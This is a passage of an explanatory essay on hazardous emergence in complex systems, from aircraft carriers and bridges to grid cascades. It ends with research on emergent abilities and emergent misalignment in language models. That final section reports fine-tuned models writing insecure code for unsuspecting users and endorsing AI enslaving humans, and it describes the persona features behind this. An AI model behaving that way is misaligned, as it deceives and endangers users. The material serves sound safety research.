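Other researchers looked at what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Routine work on the flight deck followed a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Several people checked each critical step, and even junior sailors could halt a landing. If this account is right, an organisation can switch between the two kinds of authority that Perrow thought incompatible.

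But a good safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which had never suffered an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of near misses, some of which arose from the safety measures themselves. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and three colleagues raised a different objection in 2009. They argued that air traffic control, a favourite example of high reliability, is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Wide gaps between aircraft, for instance, give a controller time to correct a mistake. They thus took Perrow's variables seriously but rejected his fatalism, since designers can change coupling. Rushby, who finds his own diagnosis very similar to Perrow's, also aims to reduce complexity and coupling.

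### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's own theory, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), starts from the difference between a reliable component and a safe system. She uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from sensors in the lander's legs as the legs unfolded. The software would have treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such a signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it. In Leveson's view, neither the legs nor the software failed, and making either more reliable would not have helped.

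She therefore treats safety as a control problem. An analyst states what must never happen, such as the engines stopping in mid-air, and then identifies everyone and everything that can prevent it, from a valve to a regulator. Each controller needs a means of acting, feedback about the system, and an accurate enough picture of its state. The analyst then asks how a control action could do harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasts too long or not long enough.

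Applying this approach to the Iberian grid reveals problems at several levels. The operators could act only slowly and could not see the voltage inside many plants. Renewable plants could have controlled the voltage, but nobody had told them to. Regulators imposed no financial penalty on conventional plants that did too little to control it. This diagnosis is close to the panel's and gives engineers more to work on than Perrow's verdict would.

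One objection to Perrow's theory also applies to Leveson's, because almost any accident looks like inadequate control afterwards. A fairer test is whether her method finds hazards in advance. Leveson reports that an analysis of the US missile defence system using her method found so many ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. That result is impressive, but she is reporting on her own method. Carhart and colleagues found that her method and two similar ones lacked guidance on how to apply them, and that they were used to varying extents in practice.

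### Remedies and their costs

Rushby recommends several ways to prevent or control unplanned interactions. One is partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and its own turns on the processor, so that a faulty program cannot overwrite another's data or use up its processor time. Each program's share must cover its busiest periods, and other programs cannot use the capacity it leaves idle. Suppose five programs each use 10 per cent of a processor most of the time but 30 per cent at their busiest. One processor could usually run all five if they shared its capacity, but guaranteeing each program its maximum takes 150 per cent, so a second processor is needed. Partitioning also cannot prevent physical interactions between components. On Concorde's fatal flight in July 2000, a burst tyre threw a piece of rubber against the wing and ruptured a fuel tank.

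Engineers can also monitor components, and the assumptions behind their design, and shut down any component that goes outside its limits. This causes false alarms, and the shutdown itself can do damage. The protective devices on Spanish power plants were monitors of this kind. They disconnected plants to protect them, and the combined disconnections spread the blackout. Albustami and Taha propose a monitor that calculates how one disconnection would affect the voltage at other plants. In a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the time the method covers. But it needs accurate data about each plant, which the Spanish operators did not have.

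Removing unneeded functions prevents needless interactions. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because of software reused from Ariane 4. One routine kept running after lift-off, although it had no purpose on the new rocket by then. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the routine grew too large for the space reserved for it. The main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software, and both shut down. The makers had kept the routine partly because changing software that worked seemed risky. This concern was reasonable, because every tailored version needs new tests and loses the evidence from years of use.

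The US Federal Aviation Administration typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Manufacturers therefore prefer to modify an old type, because regulators then concentrate on what has changed. Boeing had the 737 MAX approved this way, as a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's new software could push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

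Extra safety margin also costs money. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica began running the grid more cautiously to strengthen voltage control. This had cost €711 million by the end of April 2026, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026).

Certifying a whole system also requires deciding what the system includes. Both aircraft that collided over Überlingen were certified, but their certificates did not cover the controller in Zurich, his telephone lines or the rules about whom the pilots should obey.

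## What separates benign from hazardous emergence

Engineers often want emergent behaviour, because connecting systems has little point unless they can do more together than apart. In a talk to IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of specialists in dependable computing, Hermann Kopetz sorted this behaviour by whether anyone expected it and whether it does good or harm.

| | Beneficial | Detrimental |
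|---|---|---|
| Expected | The normal case, which designers intend | Designers avoid it by following known rules |
| Unexpected | A pleasant surprise | The problem |

Kopetz and colleagues hope that growing knowledge will move behaviours from the bottom right of the table to the top right. This happened with deadlock, which computing students now learn to prevent.

The table works well for behaviour that has already occurred, but it is less useful beforehand because nobody can list the behaviours that belong in the bottom row. The top right-hand cell is also too optimistic. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Doctors have long known how to slow resistance, yet by one widely used estimate resistant infections killed about 1.27 million people in 2019. A more detailed table from the Gaudí project (2025), a collection of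 articles on systems design, includes side effects that designers foresaw but underestimated. The conflicting instructions at Überlingen would belong in that category, given the earlier near miss in Japan.

An overseer needs signs of danger that someone can check before any harm occurs.

### Surprise and abruptness

Neither surprise nor abruptness reliably separates hazardous emergence from benign emergence, since harmful and harmless examples are easy to find among both surprising and expected behaviours, and among both abrupt and gradual ones. Both are still plausible signs of danger, because people have no alarm or plan for a behaviour they have not thought of, and a sudden change leaves little time to react.

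| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | The glider gun in Conway's Game of Life | The flash crash of 2010 |
| Expected | A flock of starlings at dusk | A tornado in Oklahoma in May |
| Sudden | An audience starting to clap in time | The Iberian blackout |
| Gradual | Walkers wearing a path across a field | Bacteria becoming resistant to a drug |

So neither surprise nor abruptness is necessary for harm, and neither is sufficient.

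Surprise also depends on what people have read. The sideways sway of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000 surprised the public and the bridge's engineers. But Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, list about 30 bridges that crowds have shaken sideways, and the earliest detailed report they could find is of a German footbridge in 1972.

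Helbing (2010), in *Systemic Risks in Society and Economics*, explains why sudden changes are hard to manage. A decision-maker tries a measure, sees no effect and tries harder. The system then passes a tipping point and changes far more than anyone intended, and a late attempt to reverse the change can set it swinging back and forth. But Helbing also describes a sudden change that turned out well. As the East German state lost its stability in 1989, spontaneous demonstrations broke out in Leipzig, and they eventually led to German reunification. (The state's rulers presumably took a different view, so it matters whose harm an overseer is counting.)

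Some sudden changes do give warning. Near a tipping point, a system typically takes longer to recover from small disturbances, and its fluctuations grow.

### One mechanism, two outcomes

Harmful and harmless behaviour often come from the same mechanisms, so an overseer can't always tell them apart by looking for harmful mechanisms. Traffic, the immune system and footbridges are examples.

In light traffic, drivers adjust to one another and everyone gets through. On a fuller road, the same adjustments can cause a "phantom" jam, one with no accident or roadworks to explain it. Yuki Sugiyama and other physicists from several Japanese universities produced one on a circular track. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, 22 vehicles drove smoothly at first, at a steady 30 kilometres per hour on a single lane 230 metres long. Then a wave of braking began to travel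 backwards round the track, forcing some cars almost to a stop, while others sped up to 40 kilometres per hour to catch up with the car in front. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) put the time before a jam appeared at roughly ten minutes.

The jam grows because drivers take time to react. When one slows a little, the next often brakes late and therefore harder. Suppose each dip in speed is 10 per cent larger than the one ahead. A dip of 1 kilometre per hour then grows to 30 after 36 drivers, enough to stop a car travelling at that speed. If each dip is 10 per cent smaller, it shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 22 drivers. Whether dips grow or shrink depends largely on how closely the cars are packed. On the track, each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length.

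The circular-track experiment is good evidence that traffic jams can form without a bottleneck, which some traffic engineers had denied. It is a poor guide to how often such jams form on motorways, because on a small circle a disturbance comes back round to the driver who caused it. The jam on the track was harmless, but a similar wave on a foggy motorway could leave stationary cars in the path of fast ones.

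Immune cells attract other immune cells by releasing signalling proteins called cytokines. The arriving cells release more cytokines, so a few cells that detect a virus can quickly start a large immune response, which other signals later suppress. In a cytokine storm, the suppressing signals cannot keep up, and the inflammation damages the patient's organs. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody, TGN1412, which activates immune cells directly. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. All six men had a cytokine storm within hours and their organs began to fail, but intensive care saved their lives.

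Suppressing this feedback is not right for every patient. In 2020 a large British trial, RECOVERY, tested dexamethasone, a steroid that damps the immune response, on hospital patients with Covid-19. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those given the drug died, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Among patients who needed no extra oxygen, the figures were 18 and 14 per cent, so the drug did not help them and may have done harm. Researchers dispute whether severe Covid-19 is a true cytokine storm, but the trial shows that the right treatment can differ between patients with the same infection.

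### What made the Millennium Bridge sway

The Millennium Bridge swayed on 10 June 2000, when people walked across it in much the same way as they cross most footbridges without any trouble. Within three weeks, its engineers blamed the sway on people walking in step, combined with the movement of the deck, as reported in Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). The bridge became a standard example of synchronisation, in which many separate rhythms lock together.

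Belykh and colleagues argue instead that people who are not in step start the sway, and that any falling into step comes later. When two people's steps mirror each other, so that one stands on the left foot while the other stands on the right, their sideways pushes cancel on a still deck. If the deck shifts to the left while their feet are planted, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes sideways more. The net push is then in the direction the deck is already moving. Averaged over a crowd, unrelated footsteps therefore add to the sway.

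Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker on a bridge. The bridge became unstable even with walkers who could not change the timing of their steps. Walkers who readily fell into step did so only after the sway had begun. Observations of real bridges also suggest that a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. Video of a crowded bridge in Japan suggested that at most a fifth of the people were in step.

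The new account is weakest on how people keep their balance on a moving deck. The simulations used two possible rules, and walkers who followed one of them steadied the bridge instead of shaking it. The few laboratory tests give some support to the other rule. Even so, the account matters for design. Belykh and colleagues think walkers can shake even a bridge with a very slow natural sway. A designer who believed that only synchronised steps matter could decide that such a bridge was safe, because nobody walks that slowly.

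Their formula for the threshold is simple. Damping is whatever drains energy from the sway, such as friction in the joints. Let c be the bridge's own damping and w the amount that each walker takes away on average. With N walkers, the damping left is c − Nw, and it reaches zero when N is

c/w.

Once more than a critical number of people are on the bridge, even the smallest sway grows by itself. According to Physics World, an earlier model put that number at about 165, close to what Arup, the engineering firm that designed and repaired the bridge, found in its tests.

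While some damping remains, a crowd makes the bridge respond more strongly to any other disturbance. A steady push in time with the bridge's natural sway moves it

1/(1 − N/165)

times as far as it would with nobody walking. With 83 people the movement doubles, and with 149 it is about ten times as large. The bridge with 83 people on it would still have seemed fairly steady, although it was halfway to the threshold.

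The formula also explains why the repair worked. The bridge's original damping was about 1 per cent of critical damping, the amount that would stop the deck from swinging past its resting position. According to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Arup aimed for 15 to 20 per cent for sideways movement. This should raise the critical number, which is proportional to the bridge's damping, to roughly 2,500 to 3,300 people. The engineering magazine ENR reported that Arup confirmed that the repair worked in January 2002 by having around 2,000 people walk across. The repair did not change how people walk or require anyone to settle the argument about synchronisation.

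### The arithmetic of cascades

The same mathematical expression describes a cascade. Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is less than 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

From R = 1 the sum has no limit, although a real cascade stops when it runs out of parts.

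| R | Expected total failures | Share of cascades that stop at the first failure | Share that reach 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61 per cent | Practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37 per cent | About 7 per cent |

(The last two columns assume that the number of failures each one triggers varies at random around R, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution.)

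A system can therefore look safe until it is very close to the threshold. Even at R = 0.99, more than a third of failures trigger no others. If an overseer had seen ten cascades at that level, there would be about an even chance that none had reached 100 failures.

The number of failures so far is a poor guide to danger, but a company can use small incidents to estimate R, the average number of further failures each failure triggers. Suppose its records show 20 separate incidents with 200 failures in total. Twenty of the failures started an incident and other failures triggered the remaining 180, so R is about 180/200, or 0.9. The company can make this estimate before any disaster, provided its staff record what triggered each failure.

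Near the threshold, a small reduction in R prevents many failures. Cutting R from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the expected total from 100 failures to 10. The same cut from 0.50 to 0.41 reduces it only from 2 to about 1.7.

In the leverage spiral, R is the price fall caused by one round of selling, divided by the fall that triggered the selling. If R stays at a half, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 2 per cent in total. But R can change, because it depends on how many banks are selling and how many buyers remain. In real systems R often rises under stress, so an estimate from calm times may be too low.

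R can also rise slowly over years. Helbing describes how this happens when safety standards slip. After a long period without a serious failure, managers under pressure to save money conclude that the standards are higher than necessary and lower them a little. They repeat this until an ordinary disturbance causes a large failure, then raise the standards again. He thinks competition similarly shrinks firms' profit margins until a modest drop in sales can bankrupt several of them and harm the firms they deal with. If he is right, a long run without failures can make a cascade more likely.

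A single action can set off failures across a connected system. In November 2006 a German grid operator switched off a power line so that a ship could pass beneath it. The load shifted to other lines, some of these tripped, and parts of the grid across Europe lost power.

### Amplifying feedback and correlated parts

Phantom jams, cytokine storms, swaying bridges and cascades all involve positive feedback, so it is a strong candidate for distinguishing hazardous emergence from benign emergence. Fromm divides simple emergent behaviour by type of feedback, associating negative feedback with stable results, such as flocks and market prices, and positive feedback with unstable ones, such as stock market bubbles, crashes and short-lived fads.

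Positive feedback also does a lot of good. Blood clots because each step in a chain of reactions activates more of the next, and people who lack one of the steps can bleed to death. Fromm gives the example of industrial districts, where a good location attracts interesting firms, whose presence makes the location better. The same process can also make a neighbourhood decline, when worsening conditions lead better-off residents to leave, which worsens conditions further. In the healthy cases, something limits the growth. A clot normally stays near the wound because other substances in the blood stop the reactions elsewhere.

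Harm can also arise without amplification, as when two deadlocked programs each wait for the other. Negative feedback can also cause trouble if it acts late. Someone in a shower whose water takes ten seconds to respond will often turn the tap too far towards hot, then too far towards cold. According to Helbing, drivers cause stop-and-go traffic in a similar way when they are late in adjusting to the speed of the cars ahead.

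Kopetz and colleagues describe a case where a safety feature creates the feedback. In a large factory, sensors send alarm messages to a control room and resend them if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Resending makes an occasional lost message harmless, but one serious fault can set off many alarms at once. The network then slows down and delays acknowledgements, so the sensors resend their messages and slow it further. The network can collapse when the operators most need it. Testing the feature when there are few alarms would show only its benefits.

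Correlation between parts is also an imperfect sign of danger. There is a strong case for treating it as one, since it undermines the averaging that insurers rely on and makes banks fail together. Helbing adds that firms may become alike because they consult the same advisers, in which case hardly any fail in most years and then many fail at once. But networked computers are deliberately synchronised to a common time, and this correlation makes them safer. And if Belykh and colleagues are right, the Millennium Bridge began to sway without any correlation between its walkers, so an overseer who checked only whether people were in step would have missed the danger.

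Correlation is most dangerous when it also disables the parts that would otherwise help, such as the other banks or the neighbouring power stations.

### Time to respond

Behaviour that grows quickly gives people less time to stop it, which is why Perrow thought tight coupling so dangerous. What matters is how long the response takes compared with how fast the harm grows. If a cascade doubles every d minutes and people need T minutes to notice it, decide what to do and act, it will have grown by a factor of

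2^(T/d)

before they have any effect. With a doubling time of one minute, a response after ten minutes faces a problem about 1,000 times its original size. Responding after five minutes cuts that to 32 times. Helbing reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of disaster response, where even large resources could do little to contain a cascade after a long delay.

The TGN1412 trial shows how easily people can make a delayed effect more harmful. The doctors dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, but the first symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, so most of the men had received the drug before anyone fell ill. If the doctors had waited a day between the first man and the second, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six, even with no better understanding of the reaction.

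Speed alone does not make emergent behaviour harmful, as a flock of starlings shows, and slow behaviour is dangerous if the response to it is even slower. Antibiotic resistance takes years to spread through bacteria across a country, but developing a new antibiotic often takes more than a decade.

### Damage that people can't undo

Irreversibility seems an obvious sign of danger, because it removes the chance to learn from a mistake. Boats off Newfoundland together caught enough cod to collapse the stock, which no single boat could have done, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Three decades later, the stock had still not fully recovered.

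Many irreversible outcomes do little harm. Fromm mentions the QWERTY keyboard, which people keep using mainly because everyone else does. Behaviour that soon stops can also do permanent damage. A bridge stops swaying when people stop walking on it, but in 2010 a bridge packed with over 7,000 people at a water festival in Cambodia began to sway, and Belykh and colleagues report that 456 of them died in the stampede that followed. An overseer should therefore ask whether the damage can be reversed, as well as whether the behaviour can.

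### Exposure, and parts that adapt

The Cambodian bridge and the Millennium Bridge both swayed under a crowd, but nobody was hurt in London. Exposure made much of the difference, as it does when a tornado crosses a town instead of farmland. People can often control exposure without changing the mechanism. The trust that runs the Clifton Suspension Bridge now closes it at peak times during Bristol's balloon festival, because returning crowds had made it sway.

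Harm requires exposure by definition, so exposure is a reliable test but sometimes an uninformative one. Nearly everyone depends on banks and electricity, so asking who is exposed hardly narrows down which behaviours of a bank or a grid to worry about. Exposure can also change while the system behaves as it always did. A valley that floods harmlessly becomes dangerous once people build houses there.

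Some parts of a complex system adapt in ways that defeat attempts to correct them. Bacteria evolve under treatment, and people look for ways round rules. Helbing notes that taxes on cigarettes have encouraged smuggling, and British limits on bank lending sent some borrowers to foreign branches. In such systems, a remedy that once worked may stop working. The data may also mislead regulators, because people who know which number a regulator watches have a reason to improve only that number.

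Adaptation is also one of the main reasons systems recover. Sailors on a flight deck change who gives the orders in an emergency, and drivers who hear of a jam take another road. Helbing thinks overseers should set limits and let the parts organise themselves within them, rather than dictate what each part does. This is good advice when the parts benefit from the safety of the whole, but weaker when they profit from harm to others, as a spoofing trader does.

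### Questions to ask beforehand

Two of these criteria are necessary for serious harm. The behaviour must reach someone or something it can hurt, and effective help must come too late or not at all. The other criteria mostly make help late or useless. People who are surprised take longer to notice the problem, and amplifying feedback gives them less time to respond. Correlation can disable the parts of the system that would have helped, adaptation can defeat the remedy, and irreversibility rules out repairing the damage afterwards. This way of combining the criteria is inferred from the cases and has not been tested.

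An overseer can turn it into seven questions.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| Who or what could the behaviour reach on the busiest day? | Inference from tornadoes and crowded bridges; disaster planners ask the same about floods and storms |
| What would make it grow, and what would stop it? | Fromm and Kopetz and colleagues on feedback; asking what stops it is an inference |
| How many further failures does each failure trigger, and is that number rising? | Standard mathematics of cascades; Helbing on shrinking safety margins |
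| Would the parts react in the same way to the same shock? | Helbing; Haldane and May on banks |
| Can someone notice and stop it before it does serious harm? | Perrow on tight coupling; Helbing on delay |
| Which losses would be permanent? | Inference |
| Would the parts find a way round the remedy? | Inference from bacteria, taxes and bank lending |

Surprise and abruptness are missing because they sort the cases badly, although a sudden behaviour may still call for an automatic response.

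Asking first whether the behaviour can reach anyone saves work, because if it can't, as with a pattern in the Game of Life, the overseer can skip the other questions. If it can, a good answer to one later question may make up for bad answers to others. For example, a cascade with R above 1 is tolerable in a model railway that anyone can switch off, but even an R well below 1 deserves attention in a power grid that people cannot restart for hours.

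The Millennium Bridge's designers could not have learned from these questions that footsteps amplify a sideways sway, because someone who had never heard of the effect would have had no answer to the second. But they could have answered the first, because they knew that large crowds would come on the opening day. They could also have asked how anyone would clear the bridge if its movement frightened people. Walking a few hundred volunteers across it beforehand would probably have revealed the sway.

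## Unplanned abilities and dispositions in a single AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these automatically, adjusting them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. The model's remaining prediction error is called its loss. Developers choose the number of parameters and the training text, but the model can develop abilities and tendencies that they did not program, such as an ability to add numbers or a tendency to give dangerous advice.

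### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's examples, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. The usual example is three-digit addition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives figures from Ganguli and colleagues: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

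Such jumps had already misled experts. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues did not think the thresholds were fixed, because better training data can produce the same ability in a smaller model. One team found that extra training on written instructions helped only its largest models, but another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

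### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that a jump can come from how researchers score a test. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
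|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 per cent |
| 0.6 | 8 per cent |
| 0.9 | 59 per cent |
| 0.98 | 90 per cent |

When accuracy per token rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the score for whole answers rises more than sevenfold. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with an accuracy of 0.3 per token gets about one answer in 400 right, so it has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and seeming to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used many more questions, the smaller models did better than chance.

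On this account, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on five-token answers correspond to per-token accuracies of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.96. The largest model in the addition example also had over 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, so the three scores alone can't show how abrupt the improvement was.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks, loss fell as models got larger, even while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to produce a long answer with every token correct.

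Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can give a high score to a badly wrong answer. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. They also think Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for a jump too high, by requiring the total improvement to be more than 100 times the typical step between one model and the next. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would give a ratio of only 8.5.

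*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never said all-or-nothing scores were wrong. These scores often measure what matters to a user. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches somebody else, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Smooth progress per token may help a forecaster, but the model can still become useful or dangerous quite suddenly.

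### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, after which scores rose, regardless of the model's size. The turning point remained on the two benchmarks where they tried smoother measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

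Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that may explain why researchers see different curves. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models of each size that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between, but the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A laboratory that trains one model of each size could therefore see either a jump or a gentle slope, depending on chance. The share of models that succeed is easier to predict than whether a particular model will, as with outbreaks that start from one case.

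Sun and Wang looked at more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps, though pooling so many kinds of model may blur jumps that occur at different sizes. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in the vocabulary of very small models that were not visible in their loss curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested. The evidence best fits the view that scoring creates some jumps and others reflect real changes in what a model has learned.

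Krakauer and colleagues think test scores cannot settle whether an ability is emergent, however they are plotted. A program missing its last line may fail completely and then work perfectly once someone adds it, but nobody would call the improvement emergent. Training may likewise "program" a language model piece by piece. The researchers want evidence from inside the network that a few coarse-grained variables explain the behaviour without reference to individual parameters.

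Their possible example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Another study concluded that the picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter test and say that no one has yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues, but they find some good evidence for abstract reasoning. Yang and colleagues identified parts of several models that turn words into abstract variables, find the pattern among the variables and turn the result back into words. The small GPT-2 models had no robust version of the first step and did poorly on the task.

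### Forecasting an ability

Researchers can now forecast some of a model's abilities before they build it. Chen and colleagues use small models to work out first how loss falls as computing power grows, then how test scores depend on loss. Berti and colleagues report errors of about 5 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 per cent for one with 13 billion.

Snell and colleagues give small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller model size. They measure how that size changes with the amount of extra training, then estimate the size at which the ability would appear without any. The method works for models up to about four times the scale of those they tested.

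Other forecasts cover larger increases in computing power but answer narrower questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that predicts one kind of loss from another at up to about twenty times the computing power. It also covers DataDecide, which compared 25 collections of training text. Experiments with 0.01 per cent of the full computing power could predict with over 80 per cent accuracy which collection would give better results on several benchmarks, provided researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

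Forecasts based on loss can fail when the training data change. Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of a model further, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque with some English. The copies became equally good at predicting Basque, but their test scores in the languages studied differed by up to seven percentage points. The copy trained without English had lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

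All these methods forecast performance on existing tests, so developers cannot use them to identify which other behaviours to test for.

### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that people should expect AI systems to change in kind as they grow. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from him, that it is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". One of his examples is uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Someone who extends a trend from today's AI systems will therefore miss failures that have no counterpart today. Steinhardt wanted researchers to use thought experiments about future systems as well as experiments on existing ones.

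His uranium example also suggests a way to forecast such a change. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they added material layer by layer, measured the neutrons, and used the measurements to predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They could do this because they understood what neutrons did and knew which quantity to watch. AI developers can measure loss, which is useful, but they have no comparably reliable theory connecting it to behaviour.

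Smoothness, predictability and safety are separate properties. Sun and Wang's curves were smooth, but beyond a certain size the gains became unpredictable. Gu and colleagues found an abrupt but predictable change in factual knowledge. A model learned almost nothing from a small set of facts mixed into web text until the facts made up a large enough share, and a formula predicted how often a fact had to appear for a model of a given size to learn it. Neither smoothness nor predictability makes an ability safe, since a model could improve steadily and predictably at writing fraudulent emails.

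### Emergent misalignment

An AI model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users intend. In February 2025, researchers reported that they had accidentally produced a broadly misaligned model. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the reply was code with a security flaw, without any comment. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks, as the researchers expected.

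The researchers had not expected the model's answers to ordinary questions, in which it asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended illegal acts. They asked it eight open-ended questions many times, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

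Betley and colleagues varied the training examples to find out what mattered.

| Training examples | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | Broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance for teaching | No similar effect |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The model obeys more harmful requests but is not broadly misaligned |
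| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misalignment, strongest when questions resemble the training format |

The teaching example is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs. It suggests that the model learned something about the intentions of someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user. The number sequences often included 666 and 911, which have negative associations, so they were not entirely neutral.

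The rates depend heavily on the questions, and asking for answers as computer code raised them. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training examples in this field also come from other AI models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

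### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, each ideally corresponding to something a person can recognise. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they became after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened 1,000 of these in the original model, one at a time, to see which made it misbehave.

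Ten features had strong effects. The researchers called the strongest one a "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other traits. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples to copy. It also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

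Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available parameters. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

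*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This may contribute, but it cannot fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues produced it in a model that had never had safety training. The persona account comes close to providing the coarse-grained variables that Krakauer and colleagues require, since changing one feature changes a wide range of behaviour. It is still incomplete, because different training examples activate different mixtures of features.

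### Reversal, cheating and hidden signals

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels during the experiment.

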